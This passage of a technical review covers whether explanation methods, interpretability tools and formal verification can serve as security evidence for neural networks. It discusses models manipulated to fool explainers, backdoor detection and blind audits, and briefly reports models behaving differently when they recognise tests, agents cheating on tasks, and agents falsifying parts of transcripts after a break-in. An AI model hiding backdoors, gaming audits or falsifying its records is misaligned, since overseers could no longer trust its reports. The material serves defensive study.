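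In 2020, Berghoff and colleagues at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) called for more work on explanation methods. In January 2025, the BSI's white paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (BSI, 2025) accepted that these methods help researchers make discoveries and companies improve their models, but called their secure and reliable use in assessment procedures and digital consumer protection "questionable". According to a notice from the trade association Silicon Saxony (2025), the problems it raises include manipulation and disagreement between methods. The BSI wrote the white paper partly for experts working out how to implement the European Union's AI Act. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) takes a firmer view, at least on discrimination, and argues that explanations produced after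 the fact are structurally unable to certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

### Defending and checking explanations

Noppel and Wressnegger found few defences designed against attacks on explanations. Developers can replace ReLU with a smoother function, so that the gradient changes less abruptly between similar inputs, or average the heat maps of several noisy copies of the input. Combining several explanation methods also helps, since most attacks target one method and do not transfer well to others.

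Some gradient-based explanations are guaranteed to be stable when the input changes slightly. A ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space, so a plain gradient map stays the same until the input leaves its region. A technique that uses noisy copies of the input can guarantee, with high probability, that the most important features stay largely the same for all inputs within a certain distance of the original. These guarantees cover only stability, and a stable explanation can still be misleading.

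Stability can even help an attacker. If similar images always get similar heat maps, a small alteration to an image can't change the map much, but it can still change the answer while the map looks normal. A defender could require the map to change whenever the answer does, but Noppel and Wressnegger point out that this would help an attacker who wants to disrupt both. They leave open how far the defences against different attackers conflict.

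Another approach is to measure how good an explanation is. Rawal, Fu and colleagues proposed AXE, which does this for models that work on tables of data. It takes the features an explanation ranks highest, finds the real records most similar in those features, and checks whether the model's answers on those records predict its answer on the record being explained. AXE never uses artificial records, so Slack and colleagues' trick does not affect it.

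They tested AXE on ten combinations of data set and manipulated model, using data on credit and criminal justice. Each model based its decisions on sex or race but was built so that LIME or SHAP would give a harmless explanation. AXE rated the true explanation above the false ones in all ten cases, with scores of at least 0.95 against at most 0.77. Two older measures, which alter the supposedly important or unimportant features and measure the change in output, succeeded in seven and three cases. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that models with the same predictions can produce false explanations that older measures rate highly. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the attack by Slack and colleagues.

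The ten successes all involve one known attack, and the test suits AXE well because each model used a single feature for all its real decisions. AXE measures how well a feature predicts the model's answers, not whether the model uses it. If a lender's model decides by sex, and some harmless-looking feature matches sex in 99 per cent of the records, an explanation that names that feature instead will score about 0.99. A cheating developer could look for such a feature in advance.

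Ignoring artificial inputs is also a security weakness, because an attacker may supply inputs unlike anything in the data. The only information AXE uses about the model is its predictions on the auditor's records. If a backdoored network and a clean one make the same predictions on all those records, AXE gives any explanation the same score for both.

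## Can reverse-engineering the internals serve as security evidence?

Even when a backdoored network and a clean one give the same answers, their weights must differ somewhere. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network's internal calculations do, which might expose the difference. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. A defender needs predictions that hold on arbitrary inputs because an attacker can choose any input.

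### Probes, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called its activity. A probe is a small classifier that computes a score from this list, x, usually as a weighted sum w·x + b. To build a probe for yellow notes, the developer of a sign reader would record the layer's activity for photographs with and without notes, then fit w and b to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new photographs, the layer contains information about notes.

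However, the network may not use the information a probe finds, because probes detect correlations rather than causes. Sharkey and colleagues list this as an open problem. Someone also has to think of yellow notes before building a probe for them, and networks often work in ways that nobody would guess. One small network learned to add numbers on a clock face using a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

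A circuit is a set of components that together produce one behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by changing its parts and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a preliminary example in *Circuits Updates*. The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. They traced the errors to an interaction between internal signals for harm and a signal for refusal, which made the model pay less attention to the correct option. Turning down the refusal signal alone brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. This is good causal evidence about one behaviour on 129 questions, but it leaves about nine wrong answers unexplained.

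Single units are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, and a sparse autoencoder tries to separate the overlapping features. It turns the activity x into a longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the strength of one learned feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises the average of

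‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. A common choice of m is 73,728 for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model whose layers pass on 2,304 numbers. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most and try to name the feature.

### The unexplained remainder

The reconstruction is never exact. The remainder, x − x̂, is activity that the model can use and the autoencoder has not explained.

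In the earlier example of five features arranged in a pentagon, suppose the encoder reads the activity along each direction and subtracts 0.5, and the decoder doubles the result. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the reconstruction is perfect. If the second feature, a trigger, is also active with strength 0.1, its reading is 0.1 + 0.309 − 0.5, which is negative, so the autoencoder represents the trigger as absent. The reconstruction still accounts for 99 per cent of the squared length of the activity. But a later layer with a weight of 20 on the direction at right angles to the first feature would get an extra input of 1.9 from the part the reconstruction misses, enough to change an answer.

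In real models the remainder is much larger than 1 per cent. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activity at a single layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Autoencoders have changed since then, but this comparison is a better guide to what is missing than the percentage of variance explained. A security claim has to cover the model's actual activity, x, but a claim such as "no feature for a backdoor is active" covers only the reconstruction, x̂.

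### What security evidence would have to establish

An internal explanation would have to meet three requirements to count as assurance. It must cover all the computation that could affect the output. It must be causally correct, so that changing a component has the effect it predicts. And it must still hold against an adaptive attacker.

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking a network into parts, saying what each part does, and then testing those descriptions. They find problems at every step. Networks do not divide naturally into units or layers with one job each, and the methods for finding better parts, including sparse autoencoders, lack solid theoretical foundations. To test a description, researchers often have to use artificial models in which they planted the right answer. The review concludes that the field still has much to do before it meets most of its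 goals, which include predicting what a model will do in untested situations.

Even a perfect list of a model's features would not be enough to show that the model is secure. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that features influence each other through a channel with far fewer dimensions than there are features. The weights between them therefore overlap, and a large weight can connect two features that never occur together in ordinary text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of these connections went unused across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues hope to identify such weights and remove them from the explanation, which makes sense for understanding how the model handles normal text. A security analyst would need to be more careful about removing them, because an attacker might find an input that activates both features at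 once.

### Do autoencoders find the real features?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial activity whose true features they knew, because nobody has a list of the true features of a language model. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 at a time. They then trained four types of autoencoder on these sums, each with the correct number of features and the correct average number active.

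In the more realistic version, some features occurred thousands of times as often as others. All four autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the features they found were among the most frequent. This is a serious weakness for security, because attackers choose triggers that hardly ever occur in normal use. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while another type found 3 out of 3,200 at a similar level of explained variance. So the method can work under favourable conditions, but explained variance cannot be used to tell whether it has worked.

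Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on the activity of real language models, but froze some of each autoencoder's parts at random values. If the usual measures of quality detect real features, these autoencoders should score much worse than fully trained ones.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated score for interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
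| Identifying known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A developer could therefore report good scores for an autoencoder whose features are largely arbitrary. But the experiment does not prove that fully trained autoencoders have learned nothing. One of the handicapped versions could also learn more than "random" suggests. Its feature directions could move as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, which allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a true feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

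The benchmarks also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders. He repeated measurements on the same autoencoder with different random numbers, compared scores with the truth on artificial data, and checked whether scores distinguished between autoencoders at different stages of training. Two of the measures, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin recommends against using them. The others were noisier than researchers had assumed, and even the most reliable one was poor at distinguishing between variants of the same design.

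### Detecting harmful prompts

A tool can be useful without a complete or correct list of features, as long as it detects what the defender cares about. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) compares ways of recognising jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a language model do something it should refuse. One method applies a simple probe to the model's activity, and another gives the probe the features of a sparse autoencoder as input. The scores below are the probability that a method rates a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

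| Model | Probe on the activity | Probe on autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

Larger autoencoders and more complex classifiers did not close the gap. Rahman attributes the gap to the loss function, which mainly rewards an autoencoder for reproducing the directions in which activity varies a lot. The differences between harmful and harmless prompts lie partly in directions with little variance, which end up in the remainder. When Rahman gave a classifier both the features and the original activity, it recovered 88 to 106 per cent of the simple probe's performance.

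As a remedy, Rahman proposes using a probe to decide which prompts to flag and the autoencoder only to suggest why. In 98 per cent of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten most active features had a safety-related label. Such labels can help human reviewers, but they do not establish that the features caused anything.

Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports a similar pattern from Google DeepMind, where a team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses that nobody had thought of, but simpler tools worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Developers are now building monitors on that basis. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes probes that detect when an AI agent is cheating on its task.

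### Comparing a model with its clean original

A defender who has a model from before and after fine-tuning can look for what changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on a language model with 360 million parameters. The fine-tuning data taught it to write safe database code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code open to a well-known attack when the year was 2024. Kumar ran both versions of the model on the same text, subtracted one set of activity from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference:

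Δx = x(fine-tuned) − x(original)

The ordinary meaning of the text mostly cancels out, so what remains comes from the fine-tuning. Another method, the crosscoder, learns features for both sets of activity together.

Kumar scored each feature by how well it separated prompts with the trigger from the rest. Precision, P, is the share of prompts activating the feature that contain the trigger. Recall, R, is the share of trigger prompts that activate it, and F is the share of other prompts that activate it by mistake. The score is

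2PR/(P + R) × (1 − F)

The best feature from the differences scored 0.40 in most conditions, with no false positives, while crosscoders mostly scored below 0.02. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5 per cent of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, recall could not exceed 125/500 = 0.25. With perfect precision, the score is then 2 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.40.

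So the backdoor left a clear trace in the differences at all four layers that Kumar examined. But Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that marked which prompts contained the trigger. A defender who does not know the trigger has no such labels and would have to notice the feature among thousands of others. The experiment also lacked a causal test, such as turning the feature down and checking whether the model went back to writing safe code. And the backdoor was not subtle, since 2,000 of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Attackers can also target the internal monitors, which Kumar acknowledges but did not test.

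The size of the trace matters to anyone who examines only the final model. Together, the changes from fine-tuning made up 0.6 to 5.3 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, depending on the layer. The fully trained autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues left about 15 per cent of the variance unexplained. These figures come from different models, but they suggest that an entire backdoor could lie within the variance that an ordinary autoencoder fails to explain.

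The method therefore works only if the defender has the original model and that model is clean. A company that fine-tunes a trusted model on an outside supplier's data meets both conditions, but a buyer who receives only the finished network has nothing to subtract. If someone poisoned the original model's training text, both versions contain the backdoor, and the subtraction can remove the signal the defender is looking for.

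*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the original and fine-tuned models unit by unit, without an autoencoder. The comparison helped an auditor find backdoors, traits acquired through subliminal learning and other hidden behaviours in the test models. The paper also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

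### Blind audits

Researchers can measure how useful their tools are by hiding a flaw in a model and asking others to find it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which one group fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and another group tried to extract it. The paper lists extracting a hidden goal among the tasks for which sparse autoencoders have proved useful.

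What auditors can find depends on what they can access. Training data may contain direct evidence of a planted goal, but a buyer seldom gets to see it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps without it. One language model describes the internal activity of the model under study in writing, and a second tries to rebuild that activity from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards them for accurate reconstruction. On a benchmark where AI agents investigated a model with a planted flaw, agents with these descriptions did better than agents with other tools and could succeed without the training data.

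The descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, and therefore easier to believe. Training rewards a description for allowing a good reconstruction, not directly for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples with independent methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

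That kind of finding can correct a misleading behavioural test. When Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour had dropped to zero, but the model had also become good at recognising tests. Researchers measured how its internal activity differed between a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. According to Nanda and colleagues, sparse autoencoders did no better at this than the simple subtraction.

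Blind audits are the closest thing the field has to a security test, but the rule of three applies to them too: auditors who found the planted flaw in all 30 of 30 exercises might still miss about 10 per cent of similar flaws. That estimate doesn't cover other kinds of flaw, which an attacker will look for. For some classes of network, the theorems on undetectable backdoors imply that no efficient auditor could succeed. Exercises should also include clean models, since auditors who know there is something to find may report flaws that don't exist.

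In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, apparently used no evidence from the models' internals. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, although METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. METR's report does not mention interpretability, and the investigators could not query the main model. Henry suggests that the lack of internal evidence was only partly a choice, because tools for reading the internals behind such complex behaviour are still immature.

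### The field lowers its aims

Much early work aimed to explain a network completely, which would be the most direct route to a guarantee. Two of the leading teams have since prioritized other goals. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task where they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first.

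They gave sparse autoencoders as an example of what had gone wrong. For months they had improved the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features, without knowing how much error was acceptable or what a better score would let anyone do. Once they tried the autoencoders on concrete tasks, they learned much more. They had expected detectors built on interpretable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. In *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda saw no realistic prospect of understanding enough of a model to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want".

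Anthropic's team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports a shift from fully explaining networks towards work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Another is the need to investigate incidents, where it often matters what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Translating a network's activity into text has proved easier than fully explaining its mechanisms, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

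### The case for a full explanation

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues that researchers should keep trying to understand networks completely. A detector that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning when models change, but researchers who know why it works can predict what would break it. Gao compares this approach to finding a software bug with a debugger instead of guessing from print statements.

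Reverse-engineering has made measurable progress. A well-known circuit from 2022, for a simple language task, contained more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. Each head had 64 channels, and the explanation left out other parts of the network. Gao and co-workers can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units, though only in models that they trained from scratch to have few connections. The strictest tests of a full explanation replace parts of the network with what the explanation predicts for them and check that the network performs as well as before. Gao concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on these tests.

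One reply to Gao's essay argues that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires knowledge of the whole model, because hidden structure anywhere in it could invalidate the answer. This objection is especially relevant to security. Certainty is even harder to reach in practice because some components take over when others are switched off. Another reply defends the ambitious programme by arguing that partial tools are limited. If developers keep optimising a model against a detector, the optimisation favours hiding what the detector is meant to find, and a deeper explanation may be harder to evade.

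The most optimistic evidence on single units comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from Goodfire. In it, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of tangled units and do not need autoencoders to untangle them. Almost no units in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. With the same model size and training data, architectural changes that others had introduced to improve learning raised the share to 99 to 100 per cent. If Cammarata is right that architectural problems and weak tools explain much of the apparent tangle, the case for superposition as the main cause of adversarial inputs is also weaker.

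Readable units would make an inspector's work easier, but the evidence so far comes from ordinary data. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a related Goodfire study in which removing the weakest 92 per cent of unit activations raised a language model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most of the activity is therefore unnecessary for predicting normal text, but so is a backdoor that responds to one input in a million. Even if removing the backdoor changed the loss on that input by 10, the average would move by only 0.00001, so an explanation could omit the backdoor and still pass this test.

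## What can be proved about a trained network today?

The usual methods for proving properties of a trained network don't require an explanation of how it works. Its weights are fixed numbers, so the network is one long formula, and a program can try to prove that this formula never gives a forbidden output for any input in a stated set. Some researchers hope that an explanation of the network could make such proofs shorter.

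For the sign reader, the stated set might be all images that differ from one photograph of a stop sign by at most 2 brightness steps in any pixel value. The forbidden outputs would be those in which another sign scores higher than "stop". A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in the set produces a forbidden output. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of certification methods, defines the two most important qualities of a verifier. A verifier is sound if a property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict and every violation it reports is real.

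A failed attack does not prove that other attacks would fail. A sound but incomplete verifier certifies only properties that hold, but returns "unknown" for some of them. For security, incompleteness only reduces the number of certificates, but an unsound verifier is worse than none because it can certify a property that is false.

### A proof worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

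y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

At the input (1.0, 0.4) the units give 0.6 and 0.4, so y is 0.8. Suppose that a positive y means "stop sign" and that an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The first unit gives at least 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the second at most 1.1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.6. Therefore

y ≥ 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2

and no permitted change can make y negative. This method, interval bound propagation, covers infinitely many inputs with a few additions.

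If the attacker can change each input by 0.15, the first unit gives at least 0.3 and the second at most 0.7, so the lower bound on y is −0.1. The verifier has to return "unknown", although the true minimum of y is 0.2 and no attack exists. The bound is too low because it is calculated with x₁ at 0.85 in the first unit and at 1.15 in the second, and x₁ can't have both values at once.

A verifier can tighten the bound by recording how each unit depends on the inputs. Both units stay on throughout this region, so the formula simplifies to y = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1. Its lowest value, at x₁ = 0.85 and x₂ = 0.55, is 0.2, which completes the proof.

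Another way is branch and bound, which divides the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. Suppose the verifier splits the region at x₁ = 1. The intervals give y ≥ 2 × 0.3 − 0.55 = 0.05 for the lower half and y ≥ 2 × 0.45 − 0.7 = 0.2 for the upper half. Both bounds are positive, so the crude method now succeeds. If either bound had not been positive, the verifier would have split that half again.

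Units that are on for some permitted inputs and off for others cause most of the work. If the input is (0.8, 0.3) and the changes are again up to 0.15, the sum inside the second unit ranges from −0.2 to 0.4. No single linear expression equals the unit's output over that range, but a straight line can lie above it. For a sum z between l < 0 and u > 0, the line is

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Intervals alone give y ≥ 0 here, which does not prove that y is positive. The line gives y ≥ 0.2. Branching on the unit gives y ≥ 0.4 when it is off and y ≥ 0.3 when it is on, and 0.3 is the true minimum. With k such unstable units there can be 2ᵏ cases, so a verifier needs bounds tight enough to settle most of them early.

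### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

In 2017, Katz and colleagues presented a verifier called Reluplex and applied it to networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and chooses one of five turn advisories. Checking a single property took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished.

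Verification programs now handle the same networks easily. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three of the programs entered solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of about two minutes per task. The winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on many of them. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and processes many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

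In the main part of the competition, the winner solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. But 1,080 of the tasks concern text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and the winner solved 91 per cent of the rest. SuperSimple, a program that tries one attack and one proof without branching, solved 46 per cent of all the tasks.

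| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 100% |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |
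| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% |
| Generators of road scenes | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 95.2% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The road-scene generators are large, but only five of their inputs can vary. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 tasks let the attacker change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are tiny, yet the winner failed on more than a third of their tasks, even though the allowed change was a single brightness step. Their internal operations are harder to bound than ReLU.

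A task also counts as "solved" if the verifier finds an attack. The traffic-sign networks, whose weights are nearly all +1 or −1, had to withstand budgets between 1 and 15. The winner found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 tasks, and no program proved any of the networks robust on any photograph. The shares of tasks solved are also not estimates of how many ordinary photographs a developer could certify, because submitters often leave out tasks that a simple method can solve.

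Verifiers are software and contain errors. Eight of the thirteen programs, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so a false proof is detected only if another program finds a counterexample. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, while the next best program reported 123. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere in the competition. It may have a better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The competition results can't show which, because most of the images for which an attack had been found were removed when these tasks were created.

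Some of the tasks now contain deliberately hidden counterexamples. In the longer term, the organisers would like every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. This would be especially useful for programs like Vibecheck, which two researchers produced in two months with an AI coding tool and which came second with 3,108 solved tasks. A certifier could then rely on Vibecheck's results without reviewing its code.

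### How much accuracy survives certification

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier can prove that no change within the budget alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues list results for image classifiers that they describe as state of the art. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained these classifiers specifically to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images, and the last column gives the share on which it ran out of time.

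| Test images | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

With a budget of 8, the best CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard keeps 73.71 per cent accuracy under known attacks, about twice the certified figure. Better verification of the certified network could hardly close this gap, because its robust accuracy would be at most 36.83 per cent even if every undecided image turned out to be safe. The loss comes from training, because a network trained to keep its bounds tight is a less capable classifier. A developer therefore has to choose between a network that resists all known attacks on most images and one that resists all possible attacks within the budget on about a third of them.

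Verification also takes a lot of computing. Kaulen ran 60,000 checks on six networks, and 2,994 of them reached the time limit without a result. Those checks alone took about 35 days of computing time.

### Certificates by majority vote

Randomised smoothing can certify much larger networks because it treats the network as something to query and never looks at its layers. The user makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and runs the network on all of them. The most frequent answer becomes the output. If the network gives that answer with probability p on a random noisy copy, and p is more than ½, then no change to the image shorter than

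R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome of the vote. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and length means straight-line (ℓ₂) distance.

The reason is that the noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud. The worst case for the defender is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. In that case, after a move of length r, the probability of the original answer is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above ½ until r reaches σΦ⁻¹(p). The expression σΦ⁻¹(p) also appears in the theorem of Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, as an upper bound on the distance from a typical noisy copy to the nearest error. A change too small to alter the majority vote can therefore still alter the network's answer on a single copy.

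With σ = 0.5, on a scale where each number in the image runs from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. A change of this length, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of a colour photograph, alters each number by about three quarters of one brightness step. The attacker can also concentrate the change in a few places, but a 40-by-40-pixel sticker that raises the green values by 200 steps makes a change of length about 31, which is 27 times the certified radius.

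Nobody can calculate p exactly for a real network, so the user estimates it from samples and accepts a small risk of error. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the user can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. If 100,000 copies all receive the same answer, the radius rises only to about 3.8σ, and few applications could run the network 100,000 times for each photograph. The certificate also applies only to the majority vote, so a developer who deploys the network without the vote has no guarantee.

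More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, point out that no single noise level σ works well for both small and large radii, because the best value varies from image to image. They use a second network to choose σ for each image. An attacker might then try to change the choice of σ rather than the answer, so they smooth the second network as well. They prove that the result is safe up to the smaller of the two networks' radii, and that the probability of a false certificate is at most the sum of the probabilities for each network. This makes the system about 60 per cent slower in use. On CIFAR-10, at radii from 0.5 to 1.0, certified accuracy was 15.6 to 20 per cent higher in relative terms than with earlier methods of varying the noise. On ImageNet, they report gains of 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 per cent at radii of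 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

Networks trained on clean photographs do poorly on noisy ones. Many systems therefore clean each noisy copy first with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used this approach to certify 71 per cent accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a photograph, alters each pixel value by a third of a brightness step. The cleaned images still differ from real ones, especially when the noise is heavy. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), training the classifier to allow for this difference raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 89.8 to 92 per cent at a radius of 1.25.

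A radius of 0.5 and a budget of 8 steps are not directly comparable because they measure distance differently. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps moves it a distance of 1.74, which is outside the 0.5 radius. But the attacker in the smoothing model can stay within that radius while changing one number by far more than 8 steps. A certified accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless its distance measure and budget are also reported.

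### Proofs about text

Guarantees for language are much more limited. The text classifiers in the competition are small filters that run on the output of a language model, Sentence-BERT. Sentence-BERT turns a sentence into a list of numbers, reduced to 30 for these tasks, and the filter, a network with 128 hidden units, sorts the list into one of two classes. One filter recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. To define a task, the researchers generated variants of a sentence with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing. They converted the sentence and its variants into numbers and drew the smallest box that contains the results. The verifier then had to prove that the filter gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

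The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Neither result applies directly to sentences. A counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces, and an attacker may use a phrasing that lies outside the boxes. The proofs also cover only the small filter, not the Sentence-BERT model that produces its input.

Large language models are transformers, but the transformers in the image tasks had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Even for these, the winner proved robustness for only 61.5 per cent of the images. *ZonoGPT* (2026), by Duong, Le and Nguyen, is early work towards verifying large GPT-type models. But a proof would also need a specification, and nobody has an exact definition of a harmful answer.

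### Why no verifier can be fast on every network

Better programs and faster computers will extend these results, but most computer scientists believe that no method can quickly certify robustness for every ReLU network. An adversarial input is easy to check once someone has found it, so the question of whether one exists is in NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check. Certifying robustness means proving that no adversarial input exists, which belongs to the mirror-image class, co-NP. For ReLU networks this problem is co-NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would also quickly solve every other problem in co-NP, such as proving that a logical formula can never be true.

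*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows how to turn a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of m conditions such as "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network outputs the number of conditions satisfied. A few extra ReLU units make in-between inputs such as ½ count as neither true nor false. The output can reach m only if some choice of true and false satisfies all the conditions. Proving that the output always stays below m is therefore the same as proving that the formula can never be true.

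Wurm then classifies other security questions by how they combine "there is" and "for every". Each switch from one to the other moves a question up one level in the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by difficulty.

| Question | Form | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer the same for every permitted change? | For every input | co-NP-complete |
| Is the output independent of the secret part of the input? | For every pair of inputs | co-NP-complete |
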